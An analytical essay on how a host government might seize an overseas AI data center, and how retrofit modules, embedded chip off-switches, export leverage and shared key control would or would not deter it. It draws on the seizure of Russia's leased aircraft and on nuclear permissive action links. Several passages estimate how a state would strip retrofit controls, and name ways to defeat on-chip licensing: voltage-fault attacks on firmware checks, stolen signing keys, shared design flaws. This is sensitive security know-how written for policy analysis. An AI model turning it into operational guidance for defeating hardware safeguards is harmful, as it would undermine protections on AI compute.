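A host state could take control of a data center without using soldiers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, so a ministry could order the operator to run somebody else's jobs. Soon after the United States agreed to large chip sales to the Gulf in May 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that Gulf governments might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers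 or even try to seize the chips if they decided that AI was too important to leave under foreign control. There is no public record of a government seizing a large AI data center, so any judgement about the threat has to rest on arithmetic and on precedents from other fields.

### An alarm nobody needs

Meters, taps, seals and location checks all increase the chance of detection. An open seizure is certain to be detected without them, because staff phone head office, customers lose their connections, and the government may announce the takeover itself. Deterrence therefore depends on how hard the controls are to defeat and on what other governments do to the state afterwards.

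An alarm can still help if it reaches the provider abroad a few minutes before the state cuts the cables, because the provider then has time to revoke passwords and keys.

After that, time favors the state, because it has acted openly and can put as many engineers on the problem as it likes for as long as it likes. At a site with 10,000 servers, the engineers could ruin 100 while they learn and the state would lose only 1 percent of what it seized.

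### The first hundred hours

Suppose the site has 10,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and every server carries a control on a removable management module. The module reports once an hour and holds the key to the server's disks, but nothing binds the accelerators to the module. If one technician can remove a module in an hour, 100 technicians can remove all 10,000 in 100 working hours.

| Time since the takeover | What the state does | What the control achieves |
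|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Occupies the building and cuts its outside links | Alerts the provider, which closes accounts and revokes keys |
| 1 hour | Removes the first 100 modules | Erases the disk keys; the missing reports confirm the alarm |
| 35 hours | Has cleared about a third of the site | Nothing more |
| 100 hours | Removes the last module | Nothing more |
| A few weeks | Runs its own software across the cluster | Nothing more |

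A hundred hours is a little over four days if three shifts of 100 technicians work around the clock. The actual delay would be shorter, because accelerators without a binding can keep computing until a technician reaches them.

The state would probably need longer to get useful work out of the cluster than to remove the controls. It would need the administrators' passwords or have to reinstall the software on 10,000 machines, and it would need people who can run very large jobs. Losing the operator's staff might delay it more than the retrofit would.

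The labor is also cheap, costing 1 million dollars if technicians are paid 100 dollars an hour. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt facility with recent NVIDIA chips earns nearly 200 million dollars a month at full capacity. The 10,000 servers draw up to 145 megawatts, so at the same rate they would earn about 290 million dollars a month. That would cover the cost of the technicians in under three hours.

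A strong enclosure would slow the state more. If a specialist needed a full day to open each server safely, 100 specialists would need 100 days. That delay has some value because the world's stock of computing power keeps growing. If it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, the figure Petrie and Aarne cite, the site's share of the world total would shrink by about a fifth in 100 days. But the state would still end up with most of the 80,000 accelerators unless the enclosures reliably destroyed them during a break-in.

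### What the state gets

The state would almost certainly get the computing power, because no loose retrofit can withhold it. If the 80,000 accelerators were H100s, the state could finish a training run ten times the EU's threshold in perhaps six weeks. Sanctions that took three months to agree would come well after that.

Retrofits do much better at protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The provider can encrypt the stored weights and keep the key in a module that erases it if somebody opens the server or a renewal message from abroad fails to arrive, which leaves the state with disks it can't read. False alarms do little harm because the provider has other copies, and reloading a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link takes about 13 minutes. The operator can therefore use a very sensitive trigger.

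A state could get around this protection in two ways. Weights in active use sit in the accelerator's memory, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing isn't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks, a limit Ansari notes for such systems generally. A state that kept the servers running might therefore be able to read the weights out. It could also steal them beforehand, since a recruited employee could copy the model in the same 13 minutes a week before the takeover, on a date the state chose.

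Customer data is harder to erase safely, because the site may hold the only copy. Host governments can require companies to keep data inside the country, which may rule out a backup abroad. An operator could leave the encrypted data on site and keep a spare key elsewhere, so that erasing the local key would suspend access without destroying the data. Before installing any servers, it would need to establish whether local law allows this. Just Security mentions proposals for "data embassies", where US law would govern data stored in a Gulf data center. That would strengthen the owner's legal position, but it wouldn't physically prevent someone at the site from taking the data.

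Continued service is the easiest thing to withhold, and withholding it requires no device on the server. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that a model running in a local data center falls behind without ongoing access to its provider. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how quickly a government can cut that access. In June 2026 the US government sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. International access to the more widely used model returned on July 1, with tighter guardrails. A state that lost such a service could still download open-weight models and run them on the seized computers.

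In the June episode, foreign customers lost access without having done anything wrong. The United States may also have thereby unintentionally given other governments more reason to want computers and models under their own control.

A government might also seize a site simply to deny it to the owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country able to take even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing offline could probably do real harm to others. Erasing keys or disabling accelerators is no defense against a state with that aim, since it helps put the site out of use.

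### Spares, updates and the next delivery

Owners and their governments can refuse to sell the state anything more. How much that hurts depends on what they withhold.

Withholding spare parts would disable a seized facility slowly. At the failure rate from Meta's training run, the site would have about 14,000 failures a year. If each failure permanently destroyed one accelerator, 84 percent of the accelerators would still work after one year and 59 percent after three. If each failure instead disabled a whole eight-accelerator server and nobody repaired anything, a quarter of the servers would still work after one year. A state that moved working parts between broken servers would be much closer to the first result.

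Software updates matter less, at least for a while. The installed versions keep working, and a cluster that the state has cut off from the internet needs security patches less.

Losing future chips is the most serious of these penalties. The world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, so the site's share of that stock would fall to a twelfth of its original level after three years, even if nothing broke. China could not easily make up the difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its output of AI chips at 1 to 2 percent of the US total in 2026.

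The threat of losing future chips is strongest early on. According to Just Security, the 2025 arrangement would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) buy 500,000 NVIDIA chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, and the planned campus could eventually hold up to 2.5 million. A government that seized 80,000 accelerators in the first year would give up more than six times that many in every later year. Once the campus held 2.5 million, the government could seize five years' worth of deliveries but would lose future ones. The oldest chips would have lost much of their value by then.

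Investors face a similar shift. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, an advertisement for the law firm's treaty work, explains that a host gains bargaining power once the money is spent, because nobody can move a data center to another country. Foreign investors can often bring an arbitration claim under an investment treaty, but the usual remedy is money rather than the return of the asset. If the state paid full compensation, the seizure would amount to a forced purchase. A rich government that couldn't buy enough chips openly might pay that price.

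### A switch inside the chip

A control that the state can't unscrew would change the calculation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes one in which thousands of separate security blocks, spread across the accelerator, each follow the same procedure:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
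3. An authorizer elsewhere signs the number with a private key. The signed reply is a license.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

The chip stops unless someone acts to keep it running, because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to an accelerator that somebody has shielded and disconnected. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

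After a seizure, the authorizer would only have to stop signing. The state couldn't find a signing key on the chips, which hold only the public key, and unplugging the servers to move them would reset every allowance to zero. To use a chip, the state would have to disable most of the chip's blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If it edited 5,000 blocks on each of 80,000 accelerators at one minute per edit, the work would take about 760 years of machine time. The one-minute figure is invented and probably generous.

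A state would therefore look for a shortcut that works on every chip at once, such as a design flaw shared by all the blocks, a weakness in the signature method or a stolen signing key. To counter this, the proposal calls for several different block designs, audits of sample chips and a signing key split among several parties. But it is designed mainly to stop a secret non-state project with around $1 billion, and it treats a state openly attacking chips in its possession as an "ambitious" case. Ansari also thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors looks tight once each block includes defenses against power measurement and deliberate voltage faults.

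The length of licenses is a further problem. The proposal suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop honest users. But if the state kept the power on, 80,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed could complete four training runs at the EU's threshold on a week's allowance. Shorter licenses would cause trouble in a war. According to Brookings, Iranian drone strikes on March 1 damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East and interrupted their power. Accelerators with embedded switches would have restarted there with no allowance, when connections abroad were least reliable.

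No accelerator on sale today is known to contain such blocks, and the earlier estimates suggest they are years away. Firmware licensing could come sooner, and CNAS suggests it as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion, but it is weaker against a state. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature, and a chip without protection against this may then accept unauthorized firmware.

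### Russia's leased aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were using more than 400 aircraft, worth roughly 10 billion dollars, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. EU sanctions gave the lessors until March 28 to end the leases. On March 14 Russia adopted a law that let its airlines register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them, and most never came back.

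The lessors knew which planes they had lost, and anybody could follow many of them on public flight trackers, but this did not change who controlled them. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, and Bermuda and Ireland, which had registered most of the aircraft, suspended their safety certificates. Russian airlines still kept a large domestic network running for years, using parts taken from grounded planes or imported through third countries.

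Russian airlines lost many international routes, partly because a lessor could ask a foreign court to hold an aircraft after it landed. That probably gave the owners some leverage. In 2023 AerCap, the largest lessor, received about $645 million in a settlement for 17 aircraft that Aeroflot had leased. In 2025 the High Court in London ruled that insurers had to cover losses on many others. The owners mostly recovered money rather than aircraft, as Quinn Emanuel's account of treaty claims would suggest.

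The comparison with aircraft probably overstates how much withheld parts would hurt the host of a data center. A badly maintained aircraft can kill its passengers, while a failed accelerator only spoils a computing job, so the state can run its accelerators until they break. Accelerators also never have to leave the country. But an accelerator becomes outdated within a few years, while an airliner can stay useful for more than 20, so refusing to sell new chips should hurt more than refusing to sell new aircraft.

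### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for US weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where American custody of weapons on allied bases had sometimes been weak. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base and arrested its Turkish commander. By most outside estimates, the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs there. The bombs stayed in American hands, but if someone had taken them, their locks would at least have prevented immediate use.

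The locks on American nuclear bombs kept in host countries are a better precedent for an embedded off-switch than for a retrofit, because the modern locks are deep inside the weapon. The precedent is also incomplete, because American troops guard the bombs and the United States could respond to a theft with force, while a data-center operator usually has neither advantage.

The locks also differ in ordinary use. A bomb stays locked for decades, and its owner hopes never to send the code, but an accelerator has to work all day, every day, so somebody abroad must keep approving it. A mistake with a data center's licenses could stop a bank or a hospital, while a mistake with a stored bomb's lock delays a repair. Scale, however, favors the accelerator lock, because a state with 80,000 locked accelerators needs a method it can repeat cheaply, while a state with 50 bombs could spend a year taking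 one apart.

### Sabotage, sovereignty and shared control

Host governments have good reasons to refuse a switch that another country controls. The owner of the keys could use them in a trade dispute, and a third country could steal them. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the accelerators that depended on them would stop permanently, so the off-switch proposal recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. It also notes that the chips would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each approval, which may worry the operators of secret, disconnected data centers.

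*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that on-chip controls would be a government-mandated security vulnerability and, at worst, a backdoor for surveillance. Foreign governments have more reason to worry about this than domestic users do. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because importing states will resist giving a few chip-producing countries that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates often cite as a model, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors.

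The usual reply is to share control of the keys. Petrie and Aarne want their design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for backdoors. The group of governments that approves its software updates could also approve operating licenses.

The voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose seven governments share the power to sign licenses:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the chips | Allies a host in the group needs to keep seized chips running |
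|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 6 |

Requiring everybody's signature makes it hardest for the host to use what it has seized, but it also lets any of the other six governments shut down the host's chips by withholding its signature. Requiring fewer signatures reassures the host but weakens the deterrent. Hosts would be more comfortable with chips that ran until a majority voted to stop them, but a stop signal might never reach a seized chip, so the chips have to depend on continued approval. A slow reply then has the same effect as a refusal. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories and who chooses the members among the open questions, and says no prototype exists.

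### What the 2026 agreements cover

The United States eased its export controls for the UAE in July, but the public record does not show that it settled what would follow a seizure. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for US security interests. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moves the UAE into a country group that qualifies for more license exceptions. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

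The rule still leaves Washington its strongest tool, the threat to stop future sales. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the new status is purely administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly at any time. Washington could therefore legally carry out the threat, but it is less certain that it would do so against a defense partner when American companies have their own servers on the same campus.

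CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the UAE and Saudi partnerships vary significantly in how they balance US operational control against the host's sovereignty. In November, Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening cooperation with Washington. No published 2026 agreement appears to specify who would hold the keys after a takeover, or which penalties would follow automatically. In 2025, Just Security listed the penalties for violations among the unknown terms of the Gulf deals.

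Brookings argues for deciding which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. Such rules may protect against seizure better than any device on the server. A site that only serves local customers does not need the weights of a model still in development, and a company that never sends them there does not have to rely on a module to erase them in time.
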